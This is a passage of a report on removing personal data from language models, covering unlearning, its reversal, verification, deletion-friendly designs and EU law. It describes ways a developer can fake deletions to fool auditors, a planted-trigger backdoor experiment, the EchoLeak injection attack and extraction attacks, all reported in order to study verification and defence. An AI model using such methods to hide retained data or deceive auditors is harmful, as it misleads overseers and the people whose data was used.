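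Xiao and colleagues look at the model's internal representations. Across many texts, most of the variation in them lies along a few directions, which they call dominant components. Unlearning mainly changes the representations along those directions, and further training often reverses more than 90% of the change. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive that the share recovered along a direction is about

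1 − e^(−*c*·σ²·*T*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *T* the number of further training steps and *c* a constant. Suppose *c*·σ² is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one. After three steps, the model has recovered 95% of the change along the dominant direction but only 3% along the minor one.

The two accounts may describe the same process, since a template shared by many sentences is the kind of regularity that would produce a dominant direction. But they suggest different remedies. Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that no single template absorbs the effect. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased questions, further training brought back none of the names. The model's average score on the authors it was meant to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still poor. Xiao and colleagues instead remove the dominant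 directions when calculating the unlearning loss, so that most of the change has to happen elsewhere. They did not compare this with paraphrasing, so it is unclear whether combining the two would help.

### What more resistant methods achieve

Xiao and colleagues tested their method, MCU, on Llama 3.1 8B, using a set of twentieth-century events and their dates. They also combined it with CIR, a 2025 technique that removes dominant directions from each update of the weights. The base methods were representation misdirection and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. "Further training" here means training on 80% of the removed facts and testing on the other 20%. The last column gives results on a test of general knowledge.

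| Method | Accuracy on dates after unlearning | After further training | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| Representation misdirection | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| … with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| … with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| … with both | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| … with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
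| … with both | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

Further training undid nearly all of the unlearning from plain representation misdirection, but very little of the unlearning from the best combinations. MLP Breaking with both CIR and MCU added kept general knowledge almost intact. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, the older technique. On cybersecurity questions, MCU alone lowered accuracy after further training only from 54.6% to 53.9%, while MLP Breaking with both additions lowered it to 31.6%. On two other model families, adding MCU to base methods that already used CIR also reduced recovery.

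*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports similar resistance for a method designed for models that handle images. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy on questions about them only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

These results undermine the claim that unlearned knowledge always returns quickly. But the tests involved removing sets of facts, and a removal counted as successful if a particular training attack failed to recover them. The results do not show that the weights match those of a retrained model.

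### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) begin *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with an experiment under conditions that strongly favored unlearning. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output probabilities until the two agreed almost perfectly and, by any ordinary test of its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

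When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. Training it to imitate a model that had never seen Korean was therefore not enough to remove what it had learned. But a new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. In practice a developer has no perfectly clean model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues first used ordinary unlearning and then distilled the result into a fresh model. This also slowed relearning considerably, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained without the unwanted data. The copy was less resistant to relearning when the initial unlearning had worked less well.

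Starting from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore offer a compromise, in which the new model starts from

θ(start) = (1 − α)·θ(unlearned) + α·β·*N*,

where *N* is random noise, β its scale and α the degree of damage to the old weights. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the model starts afresh. More damage gives more resistance but requires more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining with perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation.

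The results were weaker on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. The treated model resisted relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but its general-knowledge score fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers suspect they trained the copy too briefly, on data amounting to 0.015% of the original corpus.

Distillation has less of an advantage over retraining for a request like Ilse's. Much of its appeal is that developers need to label only 0.01% of a corpus, instead of labelling all of it to find everything related to a topic such as weapons. But once a developer has found Ilse's post, it can leave the post out of a retraining run without labelling anything else. Distillation would then save only 20% to 40% of the very large amount of compute that retraining needs. If the developer distils on the original corpus without removing the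 post, it would also still be feeding the post to the new model as an input.

### Whose access matters

Lee and colleagues distinguish two aims that often share methods. Unlearning for privacy is meant to produce the model that would have resulted from training without certain records. Removing a capability is meant to stop people from recovering a dangerous skill from the model, whichever records it came from.

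The distinction affects which recovery tests matter. Someone who retrains a model on a manual for a cyberattack already has the manual, but may still restore a skill with far less effort than building it from nothing. Retraining a model on Ilse's post teaches them nothing new about her, because they must already have the post. For privacy, the worry is that someone who does not know about her seizure could recover that fact from hints, other people's posts or a compressed copy.

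When a company keeps the weights private and offers only a chatbot, the main threat to Ilse is a curious employer or neighbour who asks it questions. The relevant test is then whether rephrased questions or hostile prompts can extract her data, and a filter can help prevent this. If the company lets customers train its models, it also needs to test whether that training could accidentally restore the data.

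With open weights, anyone can compress the model, train it further or remove a filter, and the developer can't monitor or stop them. Unlearning would have to survive all of these changes, and even then it would protect Ilse only from people who hadn't kept the earlier version. Removing data before release is therefore far more valuable than removing it afterwards.

None of these tests settles Ilse's objection to the use of her data. Finding out whether that use has stopped requires checking the deletion itself.

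### What an auditor can learn by asking questions

An auditor who can only query the model can catch a careless developer. If the model reproduces Ilse's post after the supposed deletion, the deletion failed. Failure to reproduce the post is much weaker evidence that the deletion worked, especially if the developer might be dishonest.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions for image classifiers. The first faked the removal of a whole category by retraining only the final part of the network, which turns internal representations into answers. The second faked the removal of single images without changing the model. The system kept a list of the images that people had asked to delete, and whenever an auditor submitted one, it returned the prediction for a similar image that had never been in the training data. Checks based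 on outputs accepted 97.0% of the fake category deletions and 97.7% of the fake image deletions.

A developer could do something similar for a language model by recognising prompts that contain Ilse's post. A filter that looks only for exact matches would miss reworded prompts, but a better one might catch them.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no set of questions put to a model can verify a deletion. They start with an honestly retrained model, attach the old model's internal features to it, and connect those features to the output through weights of zero. The combined model gives exactly the same answers as the retrained one to every input, yet it still contains everything the old features encoded. An auditor would have to inspect the models' internals to tell them apart.

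Another approach is for a person to add specially marked records to the training data, later ask for their deletion, and check whether the model still reacts to the mark. This only works for people who added such records before training, so it can't help Ilse with a post from 2019.

### What an auditor can learn from the weights

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for traces of removed data that never appear in its output. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal representations whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probes succeeded on both TOFU and MUSE, after all the major unlearning methods they tried. The more of this information the original and unlearned models shared, the more vulnerable the unlearned model was to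 known attacks that reconstruct data.

But a successful probe doesn't prove that deletion failed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that probes can also pick out the removed data in a model that never trained on it, for instance because a removed category of images resembles those that remain. They train several models from scratch without the data and use the range of those models' probe scores as the target. A score far above that range suggests that data remains hidden in the model, and one far below it suggests that the method erased too much. The comparison is sound but requires several retraining runs.

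In their experiment with a planted trigger, they trained an image network on some poisoned pictures so that a small pattern made it give a chosen wrong answer. They then assumed that the developer knew about only 10% of those pictures. Retraining without the known ones left the attack working 76% to 100% of the time, because the other 90% were still in the data. Editing one layer cut its success to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But when they compared the edited network with one that had never seen the trigger, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images could bring the attack back in the first, while its success stayed near zero in the second. The poisoned pictures that the developer missed are like the replies that quote Ilse's post.

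Zhou and colleagues try to avoid retraining by comparing the old model with the new one. Their check measures how much the internal representations of the deleted images have changed, compares this with the change for similar retained images, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It rejected more than 99% of their fakes and was right about 98.9% of the requests to delete a category and 94.9% of the requests to delete single images.

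These results are strong, but passing the check doesn't mean that nothing is left of the deleted data. The check counts several approximate methods as genuine unlearning, so a pass means only that the developer changed how the model represents that data. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they assume that the software reports the model's internal values accurately. The auditor also needs the old model. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests on small, deliberately overfitted models, an attacker with both the old and new models could rank a deleted record above another one 89% to 98% of the time, even though the deletion was exact.

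The developer can also offer evidence of its own. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a statistic for language models: the average, over the tokens of an answer, of

log *p*(old model) − log *p*(new model).

The measure should be large for deleted data and near zero for everything else. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested on TOFU did well on this measure while also forgetting the deleted data, keeping other knowledge and hiding which data was removed.

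Their remedy is to train the model directly on the statistic, until the typical token of a deleted answer is about 400 times less probable than before. This makes the evidence clearer, but it also shows that a developer can manufacture that evidence. In their full system, the original model still drafts the replies, and the new model helps decide which drafts to reject. Someone who objected to the use of their data would have good reason to complain, since the model drafting the replies was trained on it.

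Most checks also cover only the data someone asked to remove. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that removing one entity can damage a model's knowledge of other entities that share internal representations with it. An audit confirming that one person's record is gone may therefore miss damage to someone else's.

### What an auditor can learn from training logs

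An auditor who receives the log of a retraining run can repeat its steps and check that no batch contains the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues showed in theory that a developer could forge such a log. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of cheating verification, using small image classifiers.

In one, the developer really does retrain, but replaces every deleted image with the most similar retained image of the same class. The deleted images never enter a batch, though they still determine which others do. In the other, the developer takes the log of the original training run, swaps the deleted images for similar ones and slightly alters the recorded weights. This is much faster. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the results were as follows:

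| Procedure | Score on the deleted images | Passes a check with planted records | Passes a replay of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 100% | No | – |
| Honest retraining | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining on chosen substitutes | 82–84% | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Altering the old log | 100% | No | Only with some tolerance for error |

These results are less discouraging than the paper's title. Retraining on substitutes passed both checks, but the resulting model did no better on the deleted images than an honestly retrained one, so the substitution gained almost nothing. Altering the log kept the full benefit of the deleted data, but a planted record or an exact replay would expose the change. No procedure in this experiment both passed every check and kept that benefit. The researchers report larger gains from substitutes when the data was unevenly distributed, although those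 results varied widely between runs.

An auditor can also examine the batches themselves. *The Measure of Deception* suggests that a forger would need very unusual data, which statistical tests might detect.

Rounding differences between machines make exact replay difficult for a large language model, so an auditor may need special tools. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) reviews the main ones. Zero-knowledge proofs are bulky and slow for large models. Secure hardware can run a computation without interference from the developer, but most current versions have too little protected memory for such models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest developer controls the whole training process and can alter the data, the logs and the final model.

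Even if a company's log for a new model is perfect, the company could go on serving the old one. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect this substitution. It uses cryptographic methods to check a small random share of a provider's answers, and it slows the service by less than 1%. An auditor could use it to confirm that the public is using the model that passed the audit, but it would not reveal what that model had trained on.

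## Systems designed so that data can be withdrawn later

The methods described so far are meant to remove data from models that developers trained without deletion in mind. Developers can also prepare for deletion before training by confining each record to one part of the system, logging every training step, limiting how much any record affects the weights, or keeping personal data out of the weights altogether. Each option requires more computation or reduces accuracy or flexibility, and none removes what a finished model has already learned.

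### Splitting the data among separate models

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), the scheme mentioned earlier that trains a separate model on each part of the data. The developer assigns each record at random to one part, called a shard, and the models exchange no information during training. To make a prediction, the system takes a majority vote or averages the models' outputs.

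Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 records in 20 shards of 50,000. If one person withdraws a record, the developer retrains one model on 5% of the data. If 20 people withdraw at once, their records will probably be spread over many shards. Each shard has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of containing none of them, so on average the requests affect 12.8 shards and the developer retrains on 64% of the data. In general, *K* random deletions from *N* records in *S* shards require retraining on an average of

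*N*·(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*) − *K*

records. With 60 deletions, the share is already 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the saving from sharding ends at about three requests per shard.

More shards would reduce the amount of retraining. With 200 shards, 20 deletions would affect only about 9.5% of the data, but each model would learn from only 5,000 records. In the experiments, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points, even on simple tasks.

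The developer can also divide each shard into slices, add them to the model's training one at a time, and save the weights before adding each one. To delete a record, the developer restarts training from the last weights saved before that record was added. For a single request, this shortens a shard's retraining by at most a third on average, and the developer has to store all the saved weights.

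With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the correct label was among its top five predictions 19 percentage points less often.

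Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the loss to the small number of examples per category in each shard. Majority voting could make this worse for the rare cases in Feldman's theorem. If a condition appears once in the data, only one of the 20 models can learn it, and the other 19 can outvote that model.

Accuracy fell much less, by about four points, when the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet and split only a second, smaller set of photographs into ten shards. But this method lets the developer delete data only from the second set. If a language model's developer did the same, Ilse's post would probably be in the original training data, which the developer had not split.

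Bourtoule and colleagues cite research on requests to Google which suggests that people ask for the deletion of only about one record in a million. For a corpus of ten billion documents, that is 10,000 requests. The amount of retraining the scheme saves depends on the number of requests per shard rather than on their share of the data. To stay below three per shard, a developer handling the requests together would need more than 3,300 separate models, and would have to run them all to answer a question. Researchers continue to test the scheme on image classifiers, for example in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), but needing so many models makes it a poor fit for chatbots.

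*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee of exact deletion holds only if people's requests don't depend on the models the developer has published. Real requests often will. Ilse, for example, might object because a chatbot mentioned her seizure. A model's outputs depend partly on how the data happened to be divided into shards, so requests that respond to those outputs also depend on that division. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests with a version of the method that draws each shard independently of the others.

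### Logging every training step

A developer who prefers to train a single model can record the training run in enough detail to repeat it without the withdrawn data. Abdullah X (2025) built such a system in *Unlearning at Scale*. Before training, the software fixes which records go into each batch, the random seed, and the size of each step. During training, it writes a 32-byte log entry for each small batch, keeps a separate list of the record identifiers, and saves the model's full state at intervals.

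When someone withdraws a record, the developer deletes it from the dataset, loads the last model saved before the record's first use, and repeats the training plan from there. The software inserts a dummy text with zero weight wherever the record would have appeared, and all the other records keep their places and random seeds. The software adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, so removing one record doesn't rescale the contributions of the others.

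X compared the result with a reference run that also gave the removed records a weight of zero. The two matched bit for bit in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model after the removal of a random 5% of the records. They also matched in a smaller Pythia model, and in a version of Llama 3.2 after the removal of 400 of TOFU's 4,000 questions. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison would not have revealed a mistake in the shared part.

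Repeating a training run exactly requires the same type of chip, software versions and number format as the original. X showed exact repetition only on a single chip. Large language models train on thousands of chips at once, and the order in which the chips combine their results can vary, which can change the rounding. The experiments also started from finished models and trained them a little further on small datasets, so they don't show that a developer could replay the original training run, which is where a model would have learned from Ilse's post.

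The log needs little storage. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, the log and list of identifiers took up 4.1 megabytes, while one saved state took up 11.1 gigabytes. The developer needs many saved states, because each replay has to start from one that the withdrawn record has not affected.

Even with a saved state available at every step, scattered requests are expensive. If *m* removed records lie at random positions in a run of *T* positions, the first of them lies on average at position

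(*T* + 1)/(*m* + 1),

and everything from there on has to run again. That is about half the run for one record and 95% for 20, compared with 5% and 64% under SISA with 20 shards. In the test with 2.8 billion weights, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. Replay is much cheaper when all the withdrawn data came late in training. In one test of this kind, the developer would have had to repeat only 41% of the steps.

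X also found that "the model trained without this record" can refer to more than one model. In all four tests on the smaller Pythia model, closing the gaps left by the removed records produced different weights from filling them with dummies. Both are legitimate ways to train without the data, so a developer who promises exact deletion has to specify which one it means.

The log also helps with the auditing problem, because an auditor who has it, the reduced dataset and the saved starting model can repeat the run and check that it produces exactly the same weights. Requiring an exact match would expose the altered logs that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it would not expose retraining on chosen substitutes.

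The auditor still has to trust the records. X warns that an operator who controls both the log and the digital fingerprints used to check it could replace both. It suggests authenticated logs or confirmation by an outside party. An auditor who starts from a saved model also needs evidence that the model had never been trained on Ilse's post.

Keeping these records also creates privacy problems. If the identifiers contain usernames, the log still shows that Ilse's post was in the training data after the post is gone. X recommends replacing the usernames with coded markers. Models saved after the post was first used may also retain its influence, so the developer has to delete or rebuild them. X tested only single withdrawal requests, not a series in which old saved models have to be retired.

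Even a perfect replay may make no visible difference. On TOFU's questions, the distribution of scores was almost the same before and after the exact deletion. The reason is unclear because X did not measure how much the model had originally learned about the removed authors. The deletion would satisfy someone who objected to the use of their data, but perhaps not someone who wanted the model to give different answers.

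### Modules that can be switched off

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model from parts that different data owners train separately. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative blocks of weights in each layer, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. For a token with representation *x*, the output of the layer is

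*y* = the sum of *wᵢ*·*Mᵢ*(*x*) over the chosen experts,

where *Mᵢ* is an expert and the router calculates its share *wᵢ* from *x* and a list of numbers *rᵢ* belonging to that expert. To withdraw a dataset, the operator removes its expert and the matching list *rᵢ*. The model needs no retraining.

Experts trained in isolation don't normally work well together. Shi and colleagues therefore start with a model trained on public web text and give each data owner a copy. The owner trains a new expert alongside the public one, whose weights stay frozen, so every new expert learns to work with the same public expert. In a smaller test with four datasets, the average score across tasks was 46.7 with this step and 38.8 without it.

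The full model has 37 billion weights, of which about 20 billion are active for any token. One expert was trained on public text and the other seven on datasets of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. These seven datasets stand in for data that owners might not want to share. Across 31 tasks, the full model averaged 52.4 and the public model alone averaged 42.4, so the average would fall by ten points if every owner withdrew.

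How much performance drops when experts are removed depends heavily on the subject. With all seven extra experts removed, the score falls from 48.5 to 8.2 in mathematics, but only from 80.7 to 76.0 in news writing. When Shi and colleagues removed only the news expert, news writing got worse and other tasks changed little.

Keeping the datasets apart also limits performance. In the four-dataset test, the finished system averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all four together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

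Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert completely removes its data. This is clearest for the basic version of the system. In an optional last step, they tune the router on public documents that a classifier has picked for their resemblance to each owner's data, so the remaining router weights could still depend slightly on a dataset after its expert is gone. Skipping this step lowers the average only from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss in exchange for removing the data more completely.

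The main limitation for someone like Ilse is that the switch works only on whole datasets. A forum could withdraw all its members' posts, but removing only hers would mean retraining the forum's expert. That would still take far less compute than retraining the whole model, since each expert trained on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion. But the public model's data comes from Common Crawl, and if that included her thread, nobody could switch it off.

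Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues prompted each model with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations for each opening. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a copy of the public model further trained on the mathematics data, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. They also recovered 0.1% from a model that was not trained on the data, probably because some of the texts are predictable. For private data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

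### Limiting each record's influence

Google has applied differential privacy to the entire training of a language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a model with 1 billion weights, at the time the largest open-weight model trained this way from the start. At each step, the software computes a separate gradient *gᵢ* for every sequence of 1,024 tokens, shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*, and adds random noise to the total:

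*g* = (1/*B*)·(the sum of the shortened *gᵢ* + noise).

The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.61·*C*. This obscures the contribution of any single sequence, which is at most *C* across all the weights combined. The developers used very large batches (*B* was around 518,000 sequences) so that patterns shared by many sequences would add up and remain visible despite the noise.

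The guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion. The investigator from earlier wrongly says yes for 5% of models that never trained on Ilse's post. At ε = 2, the investigator can say yes for at most 37% of the models that did. But the guarantee covers one sequence, not one person. If her post appears in two sequences, ε doubles to 4 and the limit rises to 98%, which is almost no protection at this error rate. Copies are common because the developers sampled some documents up to seven times and count each appearance separately.

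These limits describe the worst case, and the measured results were much better. The team ran the standard memorisation test on about a million samples from the training data and found no memorised text, even when they allowed 10% of a continuation to differ. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised detectable amounts.

VaultGemma is considerably less capable, however, than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 scored 39.8. On easy school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8 and Gemma 3 scored 71.3. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from its newer training methods, since VaultGemma used the older methods and data of Gemma 2. But a method that hides facts found in only a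 few documents would likely cause a large loss on trivia.

The loss of knowledge also matters for correction. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that, on science topics, an average of 39.5% of what VaultGemma wrote was factually accurate, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. A differentially private model may be less likely to reveal that Ilse had a seizure, but more likely to make up something about her.

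Researchers disagree on whether training a model with differential privacy counts as deletion. Guo and colleagues regard such a model as already meeting their removal standard. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree because every record keeps some influence, however small, and they want a withdrawn record to have none. The difference matters most to someone who objects to the use of their data, because the company goes on using a model that learned from it.

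### Leaving data out before training

The simplest preparation is to filter out unwanted material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology texts related to dangerous pathogens. Software searched each document for listed terms. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the main training data. In another version, a small language model checked the documents that the search had flagged in the data for the last stage of training, and cleared almost half of them. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

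The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered model on the removed subject and about as well on everything else. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about that subject, whereas several hundred steps or fewer usually undid earlier methods.

Another of their tests is more relevant to personal data. When they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models didn't regain the removed knowledge, but a model whose knowledge had only been suppressed after training quickly did. If a developer filters out Ilse's post and every copy of it, a customer who later adapts the model can't accidentally bring the post back.

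O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. The training took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker could train for longer. They think collecting good material on a dangerous subject would be harder. Their models were also weaker than others of similar size, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the best current systems.

Filtering works less well for removing a person than for removing a topic. The developer has to know what to remove before training begins, but Ilse may object only after she sees what a model produces, when her objection can help only with the next model. A filter also has to recognise personal information, which has no fixed vocabulary. Removing every page that mentions epilepsy would also remove medical advice, while searching for her name would miss a reply that calls her "the woman from Cork who had the seizure".

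### Keeping personal facts outside the weights

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a weakness in a safety filter, but it is useful for privacy because a model can use facts that aren't in its weights. A developer can therefore keep personal facts in a searchable store and supply them when they are needed.

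As with the retrieval systems described earlier, the operator can easily delete Ilse's entry from such a store. The operator can just as easily replace the false claim about the crash, and the system will use the new text the next time it looks her up. Memory features in chatbots work similarly. The software saves notes from a conversation and adds them to later prompts, so deleting a note keeps it out of later prompts.

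Withdrawing data is difficult because it requires finding every copy. Suppose Ilse's cousin, while planning a trip, asks a chatbot to remember that Ilse has seizures. The system saves a note, but the original message is still in the chat log. A search index may contain a numerical version of the note, a cache may hold a recent answer based on it, and the software may have merged it into a summary of the cousin's family. If the cousin deletes only the note, the other copies remain, and the system may recreate the note when it next summarises the old conversations.

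Xu and colleagues therefore argue that deleting one entry does not show that a system has removed the information. The operator must also trace everything derived from the entry and anything that could restore it, such as a backup, and then check again after later updates. If the chatbot passed the note to a calendar or another company's service, a confirmation from that company doesn't prove that it deleted its copy.

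Later training is the biggest risk, because it can move a fact from the store or the chat log into the weights, where it is hard to delete. A store also contains the exact text, which makes it a more direct target than a model's weights. Xu and colleagues mention EchoLeak, an attack in which a specially written input made a commercial assistant leak data from connected applications. An operator who moves personal data out of the weights needs to keep the store's contents out of training and control who can read them.

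### How the designs compare

The designs differ most in how much data a withdrawal removes at once and in what the developer can show as proof.

| Design | What it deletes | Main cost | Proof offered | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Single records | Retraining the affected shards; lower accuracy on hard tasks | Exact by design, if the developer follows the procedure | 1.3 million photographs |
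| Deterministic replay | Single records | Repeating much of the training; many saved models | Bit-for-bit match with a specified rerun | 2.8 billion weights, on one chip |
| FlexOlmo | Whole datasets | Loss of ability in the subjects the data covered | No remaining expert trained on the data | 37 billion weights |
| VaultGemma | Nothing, but it limits the influence of every sequence | Large loss of general ability | Mathematical bound, with ε ≤ 2 per 1,024-token sequence | 1 billion weights |
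| Filtering (Deep Ignorance) | Whatever the filter catches before training | Loss of useful documents; missed copies | Filtered dataset and tests of recovery | 6.9 billion weights |
| Searchable store or memory | Single entries | Tracing copies in logs, indexes and backups | Absence of the entry from the places checked | Commercial chatbots |

A developer could combine several of these, for example by putting forum posts in a separate expert and logging that expert's training. Removing Ilse's post would then mean repeating at most 50 billion tokens of training instead of more than a trillion, and an auditor could check the result. None of these experiments tested that combination, and it would first require exact replay on many chips at once.

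## Whether a model's weights contain personal data in law

Developers have less reason to build such systems if the law never requires them to delete anything from a finished model. The GDPR's right to erasure applies to the weights only if they contain personal data. If they do, a developer who keeps a model on its servers may be storing data about Ilse, and would need a legal basis for doing so and have to answer her objection. Otherwise, the developer can delete her post from the training corpus, filter what the chatbot produces about her, and keep using the model unchanged.

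### Hamburg's case that models store no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that a model's weights do not contain personal data. Software splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training sets the weights so that "ller" is likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts, while "he" is more likely in others, forming *Mühe*, the German for "effort". HmbBfDI regards these weights as facts about the language, not about a woman called Mia Müller.

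The legal step relies on rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Its cases on personal data have concerned items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. HmbBfDI finds no such link in tokens or in the relations between them. The paper also cites the Danish authority, which compared a model to a statistical report of only aggregated results.

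Extraction is the obvious difficulty for this view. HmbBfDI replies that a model can match its training text by chance, that deliberate attacks take expertise, and that nobody can confirm a match without the training data, which developers rarely publish. The CJEU doesn't count a means of identification if it is unlawful or takes disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI suggests that both may be true of extraction attacks.

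If this is right, people can demand access, correction or erasure for personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and they have rights during training, but they have no rights over the model itself. This makes little difference to Ilse's request for correction, because she wants the chatbot's answer changed. It matters a great deal for her objection, because once training is over, the developer can keep using whatever the model learned from her post.

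The token argument would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, because a text file consists of small units that refer to nobody. The letters of Ilse's name occur in thousands of other words, and the information lies in their order. A language model also encodes order, in the probability it gives each token after all the earlier ones. The pattern that "ller" often follows "Mü" belongs to German in general. But if a model gives high probabilities to fifty consecutive tokens of one person's post, and not to similar posts it never trained on, general patterns of the language can't explain the difference.

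The argument about effort is stronger, though later evidence has weakened it. HmbBfDI wrote that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data, and researchers have since extracted almost entire books from a commercial chatbot. HmbBfDI also mentions an attack whose 25 million queries cost $200, but objects that this sum leaves out the experts' time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. At that price per query, the 2,300 attempts needed for a good chance of extracting a passage that appears once in a thousand replies would cost about two cents. It is harder to know which reply is true, but a neighbour who has already heard half the story about Ilse may be able to tell without the training data.

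Germany's federal data protection commissioner, by contrast, stated when opening a consultation on AI models that the models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

### The European test for an anonymous model

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the EU's national data protection authorities took a joint position through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where they coordinate, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and the EDPB answered no. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and it can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the link.

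The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should consider how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what else those people know or could find out, how much time and money an attempt would take, and how the technology is developing.

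Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. For the rest, much depends on the EDPB's requirement that the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model be insignificant for *any* data subject (a person the data is about). Suppose a developer trains a model on posts by a million people, and an attacker can extract the posts of 100 of them. The model isn't anonymous, even though it has leaked nothing about the other 99.99%. A low average rate of memorisation is therefore a weak defence, and few large models trained on the open web seem likely to meet the requirement. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so two authorities could reasonably disagree about a model that produces someone's post once in 100,000 attempts.

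The answer also depends on who can access the model. An authority may require less resistance to attack from a model that only a company's employees can use than from one whose weights anyone can download. Filters can make a model less likely to reveal personal data when questioned, but they may offer no protection against someone who has the weights.

The developer has to prove that its model is anonymous. The EDPB lists the records an authority should ideally look for, including how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and who tested the model and how. If the records don't allow the authority to confirm that the measures worked, it can find the developer in breach for that reason alone. This rule helps anyone auditing a model from outside. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks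 in that test.

One item on the list, the ratio of training data to weights, calls for some caution, because a model much too small to hold all its training data can still have room for millions of posts like Ilse's.

A finding that a model isn't anonymous would bring it under the GDPR, but it wouldn't show that the model contains anything about Ilse, because the model may have memorised other people's posts but not hers. Someone would still have to establish what data about her, if any, there is to erase.

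### When the training was unlawful

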